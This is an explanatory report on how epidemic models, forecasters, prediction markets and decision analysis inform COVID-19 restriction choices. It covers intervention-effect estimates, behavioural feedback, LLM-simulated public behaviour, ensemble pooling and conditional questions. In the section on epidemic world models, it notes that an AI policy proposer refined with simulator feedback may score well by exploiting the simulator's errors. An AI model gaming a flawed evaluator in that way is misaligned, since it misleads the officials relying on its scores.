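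The uncertainty grows in the same way. Brauner and colleagues estimate that all the measures together cut R by 77%, with an interval of 67% to 85%, so R could be between 0.50 and 1.09. After four weeks, the 1,000 daily infections could become between 20 and 1,600. The interval includes differences between countries, and a modeller who uses only the middle estimate for one country will make the projection look much more certain than it is.

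The 13% for stay-at-home orders and the 81% for lockdown measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Brauner and colleagues estimated what the order added once a country had closed its schools and businesses and banned gatherings. In the Imperial model, the estimate for "lockdown" included the effects of several of those measures. Jan Kulveit, one of Brauner's co-authors, wrote under the name Jan K that this was the right choice for such a small dataset, but that using one word for both the package and the order may have encouraged people to see the options as lockdown or nothing. Forecasters who label a scenario "lockdown" need to specify whether they mean the package or the order.

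Nearly all 41 countries closed schools and universities at about the same time, so the 38% can't be divided between the two. Part of the effect may have come from school closures convincing parents that the virus was serious. Brauner and colleagues also warn against assuming that reopening schools would reverse the effect, since schools can reopen with smaller classes and other precautions. They used each country's data only until that country first lifted a measure.

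Brauner and colleagues repeated their analysis under 206 different sets of assumptions and data. Limiting gatherings to ten people had a large effect, which they defined as more than 35%, in 99% of these analyses. Another team reanalysed Brauner's data with a different model in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* (2021) and found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking. The ranking of the measures is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, which projections need.

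The estimates also date from one unusual spring. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) gives new estimates for Europe's second wave, including a 13% reduction from curfews. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined effect of whole sets of measures over time. This is sensible when the government is choosing between similar packages, but it doesn't show which part of a package to drop.

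### When people act before the government does

Governments usually impose restrictions when infections are rising, which is also when people become more careful on their own. Comparing R before and after a lockdown therefore attributes the effects of both to the lockdown. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that methods without a control group overstate the effects of policy for this reason.

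Researchers still disagree about whether full stay-at-home lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection. Wood and colleagues used daily deaths to estimate when infections peaked. Their estimate was earlier than expected, which would fit a voluntary change in behaviour before the lockdown. Other statisticians replied that the timing can't be established from deaths alone and that the claim needs support from data on movement or antibodies. They also asked whether the method, which assumes that transmission changes smoothly, could spread part of a sudden drop over the days before it happened, making infections seem to peak too early.

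Voluntary caution matters just as much for the scenario without restrictions. Suppose R is 2.5 when nobody is worried, 1.4 once people start avoiding each other, and 0.8 under restrictions. In a large country with 1,000 infections a day and a generation time of five days, the daily number after four weeks would be about:

- 169,000 if contacts stay at their normal level
- 6,600 if people cut their contacts voluntarily
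- 290 with restrictions.

The restrictions are clearly worthwhile for controlling infections in either comparison. But compared with the scenario with normal contacts, they appear to reduce daily infections almost 600-fold, when the real figure is about 23-fold. An official who relied on the larger figure could reach the wrong decision when weighing restrictions against their economic cost.

Flaxman and colleagues' most quoted figure has this problem. They estimated that interventions had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, by comparing actual deaths with a simulation in which R stayed at its initial level. The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so more than 0.8% of the population would have had to die within a few months while everyone else carried on as usual. They acknowledged that R would have fallen even without government action and called the simulation illustrative.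 They also noted that it ignored the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which makes the estimate too low.

Mistakes about voluntary behaviour are hard to detect because a model can attribute all of the fall in R to restrictions and still match the epidemic in a country that imposed them.

### Putting behaviour into the model

One solution is to make contacts depend on the state of the epidemic. In the region of one million people, suppose contacts halve when deaths reach ten a day and halve again with every further ten. If $d$ is daily deaths and most people are still susceptible, then

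$$R = 2.5 \times 2^{-d/10}$$

R reaches 1 when there are about 13 deaths a day. Deaths will tend to rise and fall around that level because people react to infections that happened weeks earlier. If contact rates stayed fixed and people were infectious for five days, deaths would peak at around 330 a day.

Feedback also changes what a policy achieves. If masks cut transmission by 20%, the 2.5 in the formula becomes 2.0, and deaths hover around ten a day instead of 13, a fall of about a quarter. With fixed contacts, the same masks would leave daily infections 71% lower after four weeks, because the 20% cut compounds in every generation. In the model with feedback, people respond to the lower death toll by raising their contacts from 40% of normal to 50%. Part of the benefit of masks is therefore a more normal life, which a projection of deaths alone would not show.

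Nobody knows the right formula for the public's reaction. Ward, Deardon and Deeth (2023), in *A Framework for Incorporating Behavioural Change into Individual-Level Spatial Epidemic Models*, compared four. They multiply transmission by $1 - a_t$, where $a_t$ is the level of "alarm" in the population. In one version, alarm jumps to a fixed level once the number of infectious people passes a threshold. In another, it rises steadily:

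$$a_t = 1 - e^{-\delta I_{t-1}}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.01, transmission falls by 33% when 40 people are infectious and by 63% when 100 are. The third version caps this reduction, and the fourth makes the curve S-shaped, so people hardly react until infections become common.

Ward and colleagues simulated epidemics in populations of 1,000 people with each type of alarm and then fitted the models to the results. When the simulated people changed their behaviour, a model with the wrong type of alarm still predicted the epidemic better than one with fixed behaviour. This is encouraging for modellers who can only guess at the formula, but the researchers had built the simulations so that people responded only to the number of infections. They also applied the models to real data from the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain. They cite a 2016 review in which fewer than a fifth of studies of behavioural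 models used any real data to fit or check them.

Even a well-fitted alarm formula does not predict how people would react to a new policy, such as closing bars but leaving restaurants open. The modeller has to supply that response separately.

### Using language models to simulate the public

In 2026, researchers tried using large language models to fill this gap. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* describes a system called GABLE, which starts with pre-pandemic contact diaries from France that list whom each person met on an ordinary day, and where. The researchers give a language model the diary, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and it selects the meetings that would still take place. GABLE combines the results into a table of contacts between age groups and runs an epidemic model forward one week. It then gives the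 new hospital figures to the language model and repeats the process.

The language models GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini estimated that people had between 3.2 and 3.7 contacts a day during the first French lockdown, down from 12.7 before the pandemic. Data on people's movements gave a similar estimate of 3.4. The models' estimates for the second lockdown varied more, from 4.0 to 5.8.

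The most relevant test for scenarios gave the system the policies France adopted in autumn 2020 but not the later hospital admissions. GPT-4o mini made the decisions about contacts. Projected admissions were off by an average of 2.8% after one week and 22% after four. When the researchers held policy fixed, as a forecaster who didn't know the government's plans might, the system did worst just before the second lockdown. In periods when the government tightened restrictions, it projected about 50% more contacts by the fourth week than it did with the actual policies.

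GABLE projected that hospital admissions over four weeks would have been 46% higher if France had kept its late-October measures instead of locking down. It also projected different outcomes for policies that a standard index rates as equally strict. Around the end of the lockdown, closing schools reduced projected admissions by 11%, while delaying the relaxation by a week reduced them by 5%.

These comparisons are plausible, but no test has confirmed them, since France followed only one policy. The language models' training data also probably included accounts of the pandemic. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease, and got similar results when they revealed them, but they accept that this can't rule out an influence from the training data. A model that relies on accounts of how people behaved in the French lockdown might do much worse with a new disease or a policy that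 no country has tried.

Any model in this section could match total hospital admissions while misrepresenting how people behave, as one of GABLE's comparisons shows. GABLE also ran the epidemic model with pre-pandemic contacts throughout, using a correction factor to scale total transmission to match hospital admissions. This version came within a few per cent of the national total, but it overestimated admissions among adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated those among older people by 10%.

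### Epidemic world models

Memon and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of AI, the epidemic "world model". In AI research, a world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a situation will change after each possible action. Their version has two main parts:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) \qquad o_t \sim \Omega(o_t \mid x_t, a_{t-1})$$

A projection describes how the true state of the epidemic, $x$, including infections, immunity and behaviour, changes under a policy $a$. It also describes the data that officials see, $o$, which depend on policy too. Because recorded cases depend on the amount of testing, a model trained only on them might make less testing look like a way to control the epidemic.

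People's own reports can be just as misleading. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which only 12% of people said they didn't wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% weren't wearing them. In their simulation, such misreporting leads the health authority to overestimate compliance and act too late.

The researchers tested the idea on all 50 American states, starting in September 2022. One language model, which they had trained on pandemic data, predicted whether hospitalisations would rise or fall the following week, and another proposed policies. Over six weeks, hospitalisations fell by 37% under the policies the states actually adopted. In the simulation, they fell by 46.5% under GPT-4o mini's proposals, and by 48.7% under those of another model that had revised its approach using feedback from the simulator.

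The extra reductions occurred only in the simulator. An optimiser will find any policy that the simulator wrongly scores well, so a better score after feedback could come from better policies or from exploiting the simulator's errors. Memon and colleagues also report that the proposals matched what the states had done at most half the time, but matching past policy isn't evidence that a proposal is good. The approach is most useful for its requirement that a model represent policy, behaviour and the data separately. It has not yet passed a test against real outcomes as a way of choosing restrictions.

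### Combining several models

When several teams project the same scenarios, as in the US Scenario Modeling Hub, the method of combining their results can matter as much as the models.

Suppose two teams project hospital admissions over the winter. Model A's mean projection is 2,000 and Model B's is 6,000, perhaps because immunity fades faster in Model B. Each projection follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 250, so A's 95% interval is about 1,500 to 2,500 and B's is about 5,500 to 6,500.

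A linear opinion pool averages the probabilities. If $F_A(x)$ and $F_B(x)$ are the probabilities that each model gives to $x$ admissions or fewer, the pool is

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}F_A(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}F_B(x)$$

The result has one peak at 2,000 and another at 6,000. Its 95% interval runs from about 1,600 to 6,400.

Quantile averaging, also called Vincent averaging, averages the two models' values at each quantile, such as the median and the 2.5% quantile. The result is a single peak at 4,000 with a 95% interval of about 3,500 to 4,500, a range that has almost no probability under either model.

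If the hospitals can handle 5,000 admissions, the opinion pool gives a 50% chance of exceeding that limit, while quantile averaging gives a chance of less than one in 10,000. An official who saw only the second result would not know that one of the two teams expected the hospitals to be overwhelmed.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) explains when each method makes sense. Quantile averaging treats the models as imperfect measurements of the same distribution and cancels much of the difference between them as error, whereas the opinion pool treats them as different hypotheses about the world. The hub decided that its models were more like the latter. From its fourth round, it used a version of the pool that leaves out the highest and lowest values, which limits the influence of a single extreme model. This version later scored better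 than either the full pool or quantile averaging.

The pool's intervals can be so wide that they hide a policy's benefit even when all the models agree on it, so modellers should calculate the reduction within each model before combining the results, as with paired simulation runs. They should also check that every team projected every scenario. If boosters prevent a fifth of admissions in both models but Model A's team skipped the booster scenario, the average would rise from 4,000 admissions without boosters to 4,800 with them.

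No way of combining models can correct a mistake they all share. If ten teams take the effect of closing schools from the same study, their agreement about school closures provides little more evidence than that study alone. And if all ten keep contacts fixed in the scenario without restrictions, the combined projection will overstate the benefit of restrictions, and the estimate will look very certain.

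## Asking forecasters and prediction markets conditional questions

Health departments can get estimates from forecasters as well as from epidemic models. During the pandemic, volunteers and paid forecasters predicted cases, deaths and vaccinations on public websites, and a health department could ask them a new question without building a model first. It could have asked what would happen under each of its policy options, but most of the published questions were only about a total by some date.

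### What the forecasting platforms published

Open Philanthropy announced in March 2020, in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, that it had hired the company Good Judgment to publish forecasts by its "superforecasters", people who had ranked in the top 1–2% in earlier forecasting tournaments or near the top of the company's public site, Good Judgment Open. A typical question on that site, *How many cases of COVID-19 will be reported by the Africa CDC*, gave a date of 1 April 2021 and named the dashboard that would be used to settle it. The answer fell between 2.5 and 5 million.

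*In Virginia, what will be the 7-day moving average of new confirmed* (juancambeiro, 2021), a question on Metaculus, asked for the state's daily cases on 1 August 2021. The community forecast 194, but the result was 1,245. The error doesn't show whether forecasters had misjudged the virus, the public or the state's policies, because the number of cases depended on all three.

Human forecasters were often as good as models. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a small crowd of researchers and volunteers predicted cases, but not deaths, more accurately than the ensemble of models. *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science, and public* suggests that human judgement helped when policies were changing because people can anticipate what a government will do. Anticipating the policy makes a forecast more accurate but no more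 useful for choosing that policy. The same was true of the two Polish models that predicted the turn in cases.

### Virginia's health department

The best-documented government use was in Virginia, where the health department and Metaculus opened a tournament called Keep Virginia Safe in April 2021. Metaculus counts 224 forecasters and 86 questions. Health officials ranked and edited the proposed questions, and staff took the forecasts to planning meetings and, at least once, to the governor. The final median forecast was within 10% of the outcome for 19 of the 30 quantities that had resolved, and within 50% for 27. Forecasters could update their forecasts as the date approached.

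One of the forecasts filled a gap in the state's models. As Omicron approached, the University of Virginia was projecting how many hospital beds the state would need, but there was little information on staffing. Metaculus forecasters predicted the average pay of travel nurses, and the platform says this forecast contributed to decisions about hospitals and their workforce. An unconditional forecast was enough here because the state was trying to cope with a shortage of nurses.

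Metaculus also acknowledges that few of the questions "were linked directly to policy decisions". A second tournament began in January 2023, and Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II Update* (2023) reports that officials had stopped consulting the forecasts by the end of September. Forecasters were still usually predicting totals by a given date in 2025, when the Biosecurity Forecasting Group (2025) asked its members about bird flu, mpox and Ebola.

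### EpidemicForecasting.org

Jan Kulveit started EpidemicForecasting.org in early 2020 because he expected academic modelling to serve decision-makers badly. He argues that decision-makers need scenarios of the form "if we do x, then this will happen". A prediction that includes a guess about what they will decide is hard to interpret, and he says this "severely limited" the usability of Metaculus forecasts.

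His team used forecasters differently. Superforecasters estimated quantities such as the true number of infected people in a few countries. The team extended these estimates to other countries with simple models and fed the results into a large epidemic model. Visitors to the website could then choose a response, such as no restrictions, mild measures or strong ones, and see the projected epidemic. The project later advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined the Africa CDC's modelling consortium.

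This assessment comes from Kulveit, who took part in the work. He says that the dashboard at one point had the world's best estimates of true case numbers, and that his predictions about the failings of academic modelling were all correct, but he offers little evidence that the scenarios improved any government's decision. The team also forecast policy and behaviour months ahead to help a vaccine manufacturer choose trial sites. He thinks this ended up mattering little because there was so much COVID-19 in so many places.

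His criticism of Metaculus is right for a government choosing its restrictions, but too harsh for a hospital or a vaccine manufacturer, which has to guess the government's decisions anyway.

### Writing a conditional question

The obvious way to make a forecasting platform more useful is to ask conditional questions. Here is one that a state government might ask in October:

> If the state orders all bars and restaurants to stop indoor service, with the order taking effect between 1 and 14 November, how many COVID-19 deaths will the state dashboard show for 1 December to 31 January, as published on 1 March?

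A question that asks what will happen if an order takes effect in a given two weeks needs a companion, with the same outcome, dates and source, that asks what will happen if no such order takes effect in that time. When one condition comes true, the organisers score that question and void the other, so nobody gains or loses points on the voided one. They should also say in advance how they will handle unclear cases. For example, they could void both questions if the order covers only half the state.

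Vague wording caused trouble even in plain forecasts. The Biosecurity Forecasting Group once asked how many American states would report human cases of bird flu, and offered the ranges 10–15 and 15–20. The answer seemed to be 15, so the group couldn't score the question.

A vague trigger is worse, because it leaves people unsure which policy they are forecasting. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked infectious disease modellers for conditional forecasts in April and May 2020. For Georgia, the experts' combined forecast for mid-May was 1,044 cases a day if the state continued to loosen restrictions and 487 if it didn't. Georgia had already begun to reopen, but three days after the survey it extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk.

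McAndrew and Reich scored Georgia as not having loosened restrictions, which gave an error of 18%. If they had scored it as having loosened restrictions, the error would have been 75%. The actual figure, about 600 cases a day, was inside the experts' 80% interval for both conditions.

Experts expected Texas to have 1,358 cases a day in mid-June if it loosened restrictions and 825 if it didn't. Texas reopened shops, and the forecast for loosening was 23% too low. Nobody could check the forecast of 825, so the result is weak evidence about whether the experts were right about the effect of reopening.

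Later policy changes are harder to handle. Suppose the state still has its restaurants open on 14 November but closes them on the 20th. If the "no order" question still counts, forecasts for it have to account for the chance of a later closure. If the organisers void the question whenever restaurants close before February, it will count mainly in winters when the epidemic was mild enough for the state to leave restaurants open.

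### Why the answers can mislead

The same problem affects perfectly worded questions, because governments choose their policies for reasons. Suppose severe and mild epidemics are equally likely, and the government will lock down in 90% of severe epidemics and 10% of mild ones. Lockdown halves deaths in both. The four possibilities are:

| Epidemic and policy | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
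| Severe, lockdown | 45% | 20,000 |
| Severe, no lockdown | 5% | 40,000 |
| Mild, lockdown | 5% | 2,000 |
| Mild, no lockdown | 45% | 4,000 |

If a lockdown happens, the epidemic is severe with a probability of 90%. A good forecaster should therefore expect

$$0.9 \times 20{,}000 + 0.1 \times 2{,}000 = 18{,}200$$

deaths with a lockdown. Without one, the epidemic is probably mild, and the forecast is

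$$0.1 \times 40{,}000 + 0.9 \times 4{,}000 = 7{,}600$$

A minister who compares the two would conclude that lockdown more than doubles deaths.

The minister needs to know what would happen if the government imposed a lockdown whatever the severity. The chance of a severe epidemic is then 50% under either policy, so the expected toll is 11,000 with a lockdown and 22,000 without one. Statisticians write $do(a)$ for imposing policy $a$. If $s$ is the severity, the two calculations are

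$$E[Y \mid a] = \sum_s E[Y \mid a, s]\,P(s \mid a)$$

$$E[Y \mid do(a)] = \sum_s E[Y \mid a, s]\,P(s)$$

They differ only in the last term. Observing a lockdown is evidence about severity, but imposing one doesn't make the epidemic more severe. In the earlier formula for comparing an official's options, $P(s \mid a)$ must also mean the probability of $s$ if the official imposed $a$.

The forecasters are correct. Over many such epidemics, deaths would average 18,200 with lockdowns and 7,600 without them, so their forecasts would score well. Someone who answered 11,000 with lockdowns and 22,000 without them would score worse.

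The more closely policy follows severity, the more misleading the answers are. If the government locked down in half of all epidemics regardless of severity, the conditional forecasts would correctly estimate the policy's effect. If it locked down in 60% of severe epidemics and 40% of mild ones, the forecasts would be 12,800 with lockdown and 18,400 without, which puts the policies in the right order but understates the benefit of lockdown. Lockdown starts to look harmful when the government locks down in more than about 70% of severe epidemics and fewer than 30% of mild ones.

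The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a 2022 forecast that gave an 18% chance of nuclear weapons being used if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, against an implied 5.4% if it didn't. Part of the gap might have arisen because a declaration would be evidence that NATO's leaders were willing to take other risks too. Similarly, a government that locks down early may also test widely and pay people to isolate. Forecasters would expect fewer deaths there, and lockdown would get credit for the effects of the other measures.

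The experts in 2020 expected more cases after reopening in all three states they considered, so their forecasts didn't make lockdown look harmful. This suggests that many of them were thinking about the effect of the policy. But the wording also allowed the observational reading, and a platform that pays for accuracy would push forecasters towards it.

### Separating a policy from the reasons for it

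One remedy is to include severity in the questions. The organisers could ask four questions: how many deaths there would be with and without a lockdown if hospital admissions in the last week of October are above 1,000, and how many with and without one if they are below. If that threshold separated severe epidemics from mild ones perfectly, the four answers would be the four death tolls in the table, and the minister could weight them by the current probability of each severity.

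The threshold has to use data from before the decision. If the organisers used peak admissions in January, a successful lockdown could move a severe epidemic into the mild group, which would hide the lockdown's benefit. They would also have to add conditions for everything else that affects both the decision and the deaths, which Dynomight considers usually hard and sometimes impossible. Each extra condition makes a question less likely to count. In this example, a severe epidemic without a lockdown has a 5% chance, so forecasters would know their work on that question had a 95% chance of being wasted.

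Random assignment works without anyone having to list the reasons for a decision. Dynomight describes rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, bettors get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the decision-maker follows a coin toss and the bets count. The result of the toss gives no information about the epidemic, so the forecasts have to reflect the policy's effect.

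In the lockdown example, randomising would cause many extra deaths. When the government plans a lockdown, the epidemic is probably severe, and cancelling the lockdown would raise the expected death toll from 18,200 to 36,400. The die and the coin have a one in 40 chance of cancelling it, so they would add an average of 455 deaths for each planned lockdown. Robin Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that it would do less harm to reject at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, and never to adopt a change at random. For lockdowns this would be worse, since the extra deaths come from refusing the lockdown. Randomising is more realistic for smaller choices, such as which districts get text reminders about boosters first.

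Forecasters may not bother with a bet that will probably be void. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a solution for markets on whether repeating a scientific study will produce the same result. If each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, the market multiplies the payoffs by 20 for those that are, so an honest forecast earns as much on average as it would if every study were repeated.

A government could instead ask forecasters, "By what percentage would a lockdown reduce deaths?" This avoids the confusion between observing a lockdown and imposing one, but the organisers can't score the answers in the usual way because they will never see deaths both with and without the lockdown. Some researchers have designed markets that pay out without an observed outcome. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), these reward honesty only if the participants share the same prior beliefs, which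 is unlikely among people arguing about lockdowns. Forecasters can also predict the result of a planned randomised trial, which is a causal question whose answer will be observed, but few trials of lockdowns are likely.

The most practical remedy is probably to ask forecasters for the inputs to a model, as EpidemicForecasting.org did. In this case, they would estimate the 50% chance of a severe epidemic, and the model would calculate deaths under each policy. The forecasts in Metaculus' *Real-Time Pandemic Decision Making* (2021) were also meant to provide inputs for the University of Virginia's models, and to help show which scenarios were more likely.

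There is some evidence that people can supply useful inputs to models. In *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts of US National*, researchers asked a crowd how well people were complying with restrictions. Adding the answers to a model made its forecasts of US cases more accurate one to three weeks ahead. The study tested forecasts, so it doesn't show that the model would have compared policies correctly. Comparing policies still depends on the modeller's estimate of a lockdown's effect, which is hard to measure.

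The inputs also have to be quantities that the policy decision won't change, such as how severe a variant is in an unvaccinated adult. A forecaster's answer to "What will R be in December?" depends on their guess about policy, so using it as an input puts that guess back into the model.

### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put its probability at about 30%. A conditional market refunds everyone if its condition isn't met. A decision market runs one conditional market for each option and uses the prices to choose between them. Hanson proposed a system of government called futarchy, in which voters would decide what they wanted and market prices would be used to pick the policies most likely to achieve it.

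Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that putting the market in charge doesn't remove the bias, even though the government no longer has private reasons for its choice. In the example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher market price is tossed, and bets on the other are refunded.

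Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect the truth about coin B to come out before the market closes will pay more for B because they run little risk of losing money. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, B will be tossed, and they will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, B won't be tossed, and they will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this market in 2025, with a rule that revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B rose to about 90%.

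An untested treatment could have the same effect on a market for epidemic policies. If trial results are due before the government decides, bets on the treatment count only if the trial goes well. The market price would therefore make the treatment look excellent for weeks before the results, and a minister who cancelled other preparations because of it would be making a mistake.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased, but thinks the problem is avoidable because it arises only when information comes out after the price forms and before the decision. He proposes announcing when the decision will be made, reading the prices just before then, and letting people with inside information trade. When the timing is uncertain, the market can include an option to decide later.

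This would work in the lockdown example if traders knew as much about severity as the government did. Once everyone knows the epidemic is severe, the two prices should imply 40,000 and 20,000 deaths, and traders learn nothing more about severity from the choice of policy. But ministers often see hospital data before the public does, so they would first have to publish it or let officials trade on it. Waiting for severity to become clear also lets the epidemic grow, since infections that double every 3.4 days more than quadruple in a week.

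Other problems would remain even if Hanson is right about timing. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that no scoring rule can make a market reliably reward honest forecasts if the market always picks the best-looking option. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a result by Othman and Sandholm in which a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by steering it towards a worse option. Traders may also have little reason to correct a price if their money could earn interest elsewhere and the bet will probably end in a refund.

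Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, and recommends treating them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. That seems about right for epidemic policy. A market would be most useful for questions whose answers depend little on what the government chooses, such as whether a new variant will become dominant by January.

### Scoring forecasts of what didn't happen

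Nobody can rerun the winter of 2020 without a lockdown, so it is hard to tell who predicts counterfactuals well. IARPA, the research agency for the American intelligence services, set up a programme on this problem. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that people often base the lessons they draw from past failures on counterfactual forecasts. IARPA found no systematic earlier research on improving these forecasts. The programme tested methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, which researchers can run again with one thing changed.

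*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a similar test for AI forecasters that uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. An AI system reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about later turns. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers. The benchmark separates plain forecasts, forecasts conditional on an event, and forecasts of what would happen if someone imposed a change. For an imposed change, the researchers can return to the saved game, make the change and run the game again.

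The same design would suit epidemics. Researchers could simulate thousands of outbreaks in which governments usually lock down when the situation is severe, show forecasters the early data, and ask for deaths with and without an imposed lockdown. A forecaster who answered 18,200 with a lockdown and 7,600 without would do badly, because reruns of the simulation would average 11,000 with one and 22,000 without. Such a test could identify people and AI systems that confuse observing a policy with imposing it. It couldn't show that they know how a real public would respond to a lockdown, because the designers would decide how the simulated people behave.

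## Choosing restrictions and vaccine policies by comparing scenarios

Once an official has an estimate for each option, choosing is easy if one option is best in every respect. More often, the option with the fewest deaths also closes the most businesses, and the official has to decide how much of one harm to accept to avoid another.

### Seventeen models of one county

The trial project that preceded the US Scenario Modeling Hub was about a choice of this kind. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked modelling teams when a mid-sized American county should reopen its nonessential workplaces. Sixteen teams took part, with 17 models. The imaginary county had 100,000 people, 180 recorded cases and six deaths, and had been under a stay-at-home order until 15 May 2020. Schools would stay closed in every scenario.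 The county could:

- keep workplaces closed until at least 15 November
- reopen them when new daily cases fell to 5% of their peak
- reopen them two weeks after the peak
- reopen them immediately.

For each option, the teams projected total infections, total deaths, the peak number of people in hospital, the chance of a new outbreak, and the number of days workplaces would be closed. The organisers then combined the projections in a linear opinion pool, giving each team equal weight.

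The teams did this twice. After the first round, the organisers showed everyone the results without naming the teams, so that nobody would defer to a famous group. The discussion that followed revealed several misunderstandings. For the strictest option, some teams had counted the days of closure from 15 May, which gives 184, while others had counted from the stay-at-home order or the declaration of a state of emergency, which gives 228 or 244. The second option originally required cases to fall to 1% of their peak. In several models this never happened, so the option was no different from staying closed, and the organisers changed the figure to 5%.

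These were the main results of the second round. The infection figures for the two middle options are approximate because Shea and colleagues give them as percentage reductions.

| Option | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen at 5% of the peak | 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen immediately | 48,100 | 0 |

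The models generally projected fewer infections, hospital admissions and deaths the longer workplaces stayed closed, but the projected numbers varied widely between models. The combined projection gave a 71% chance of a new outbreak even with workplaces closed for the full six months.

Shea and colleagues hadn't expected so much agreement, given how little anyone knew about the effects of restrictions at the time. However, the models were almost bound to agree on the ranking, because in nearly any model, fewer contacts over six months mean fewer infections over those six months. A longer horizon might have changed the ranking, since the projections stopped on 15 November, when workplaces under the strictest option were still closed and about nine in ten people were still susceptible. In the earlier example of a region of one million people, strict restrictions led to more deaths than moderate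 ones once the government lifted them.

The researchers also compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that kept full or partial stay-at-home orders. The median county recorded 48 deaths over the six months, against a projected median of 73 for staying closed, and the middle half of the counties fell well inside the projected range. This is reassuring about the projections for staying closed, but it doesn't show whether the models correctly projected the difference between that option and the other three.

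A county deciding in mid-May couldn't have used these results, because the first were due on 15 June and the final ones on 12 July. Shea and colleagues suggest using first-round results for urgent decisions, and they expect later projects to be faster, as the hub's projects were.

### Why a ranking doesn't settle the choice

Ranking the options by days of closure reverses the order, and no option did well on both health and closure. Reopening at 5% of the peak nearly doubled the median number of infections, although Shea and colleagues had thought it might shorten the closure with little or no harm to health.

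To choose between them, an official needs some exchange rate between infections and closure. Suppose the official considers a day of closure as bad as $k$ infections. The total harm from an option, measured in infections, is then

$$\text{infections} + k \times \text{days closed}$$

Using the medians above, the totals for three values of $k$ are:

| Option | $k = 100$ | $k = 200$ | $k = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
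| Stay closed | **26,900** | 45,300 | 63,700 |
| Reopen at 5% of the peak | 29,300 | **42,200** | 55,100 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 35,600 | 45,200 | 54,800 |
| Reopen immediately | 48,100 | 48,100 | **48,100** |

The best option for the county is to stay closed if $k$ is below about 140, to reopen at 5% of the peak if $k$ is between about 140 and 250, and to reopen immediately if $k$ is higher. Reopening two weeks after the peak is never the best option, which isn't obvious from the projections alone.

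The best decision depends on the size of the projections as well as their order. If every option led to 60% fewer infections than in the table, the ranking by infections would stay the same, but an official with a $k$ of 200 should now reopen immediately. Seventeen models can therefore give the same ranking and still support different decisions.

This calculation is too simple for a real county. It uses medians where it should use averages, and it treats every day of closure as equally harmful, although a shop that survives two weeks without customers may not survive 20 weeks. Shea and colleagues call days of closure a coarse and incomplete measure of economic harm, and they don't present their study as a full cost-benefit analysis.

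Medians can also hide the outcomes an official most wants to avoid. The median peak number of hospital patients would be similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But if the county had 200 hospital beds, the chance of needing more than that would be 11% with workplaces closed and 34% with them reopened. An extra patient is a much bigger problem when every bed is full than when half are empty, so the official has to consider the whole range of outcomes.

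### Weighing outcomes by their cost

The standard method in decision analysis is to give every possible outcome a cost and average the costs according to their probabilities. If $s$ stands for circumstances that the official can't control, and $C(a, s)$ is the cost of option $a$ in those circumstances, then

$$\text{expected cost of } a = \sum_s P(s)\,C(a, s)$$

and the official should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The cost should include everything the official cares about, such as deaths, long illnesses, lost wages and missed schooling.

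Suppose a government has to decide in October whether to keep restrictions over the winter, and there is a 40% chance that a worse variant will spread. In some common unit, the costs are:

| Option | No worse variant (60%) | Worse variant (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Open | 20 | 120 | 60 |

The expected cost of opening is $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 120 = 60$, so staying closed is the better choice. Opening would be better if the chance of the variant were below 30%.

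Any choice between these options implies an exchange rate between deaths and lost wages, even though many people dislike putting the two in the same unit. An official who reopened the imaginary county immediately would be treating a day of closure as at least as bad as about 250 infections. If the official writes that figure down, other people can object to it.

### The value of finding out first

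Although staying closed is the better choice in October, there is a 60% chance that it will turn out to be a mistake. If the government could find out about the variant before choosing, it would open if there were no worse variant, at a cost of 20, and stay closed if there were one, at a cost of 50. Its expected cost would be

$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 50 = 32$$

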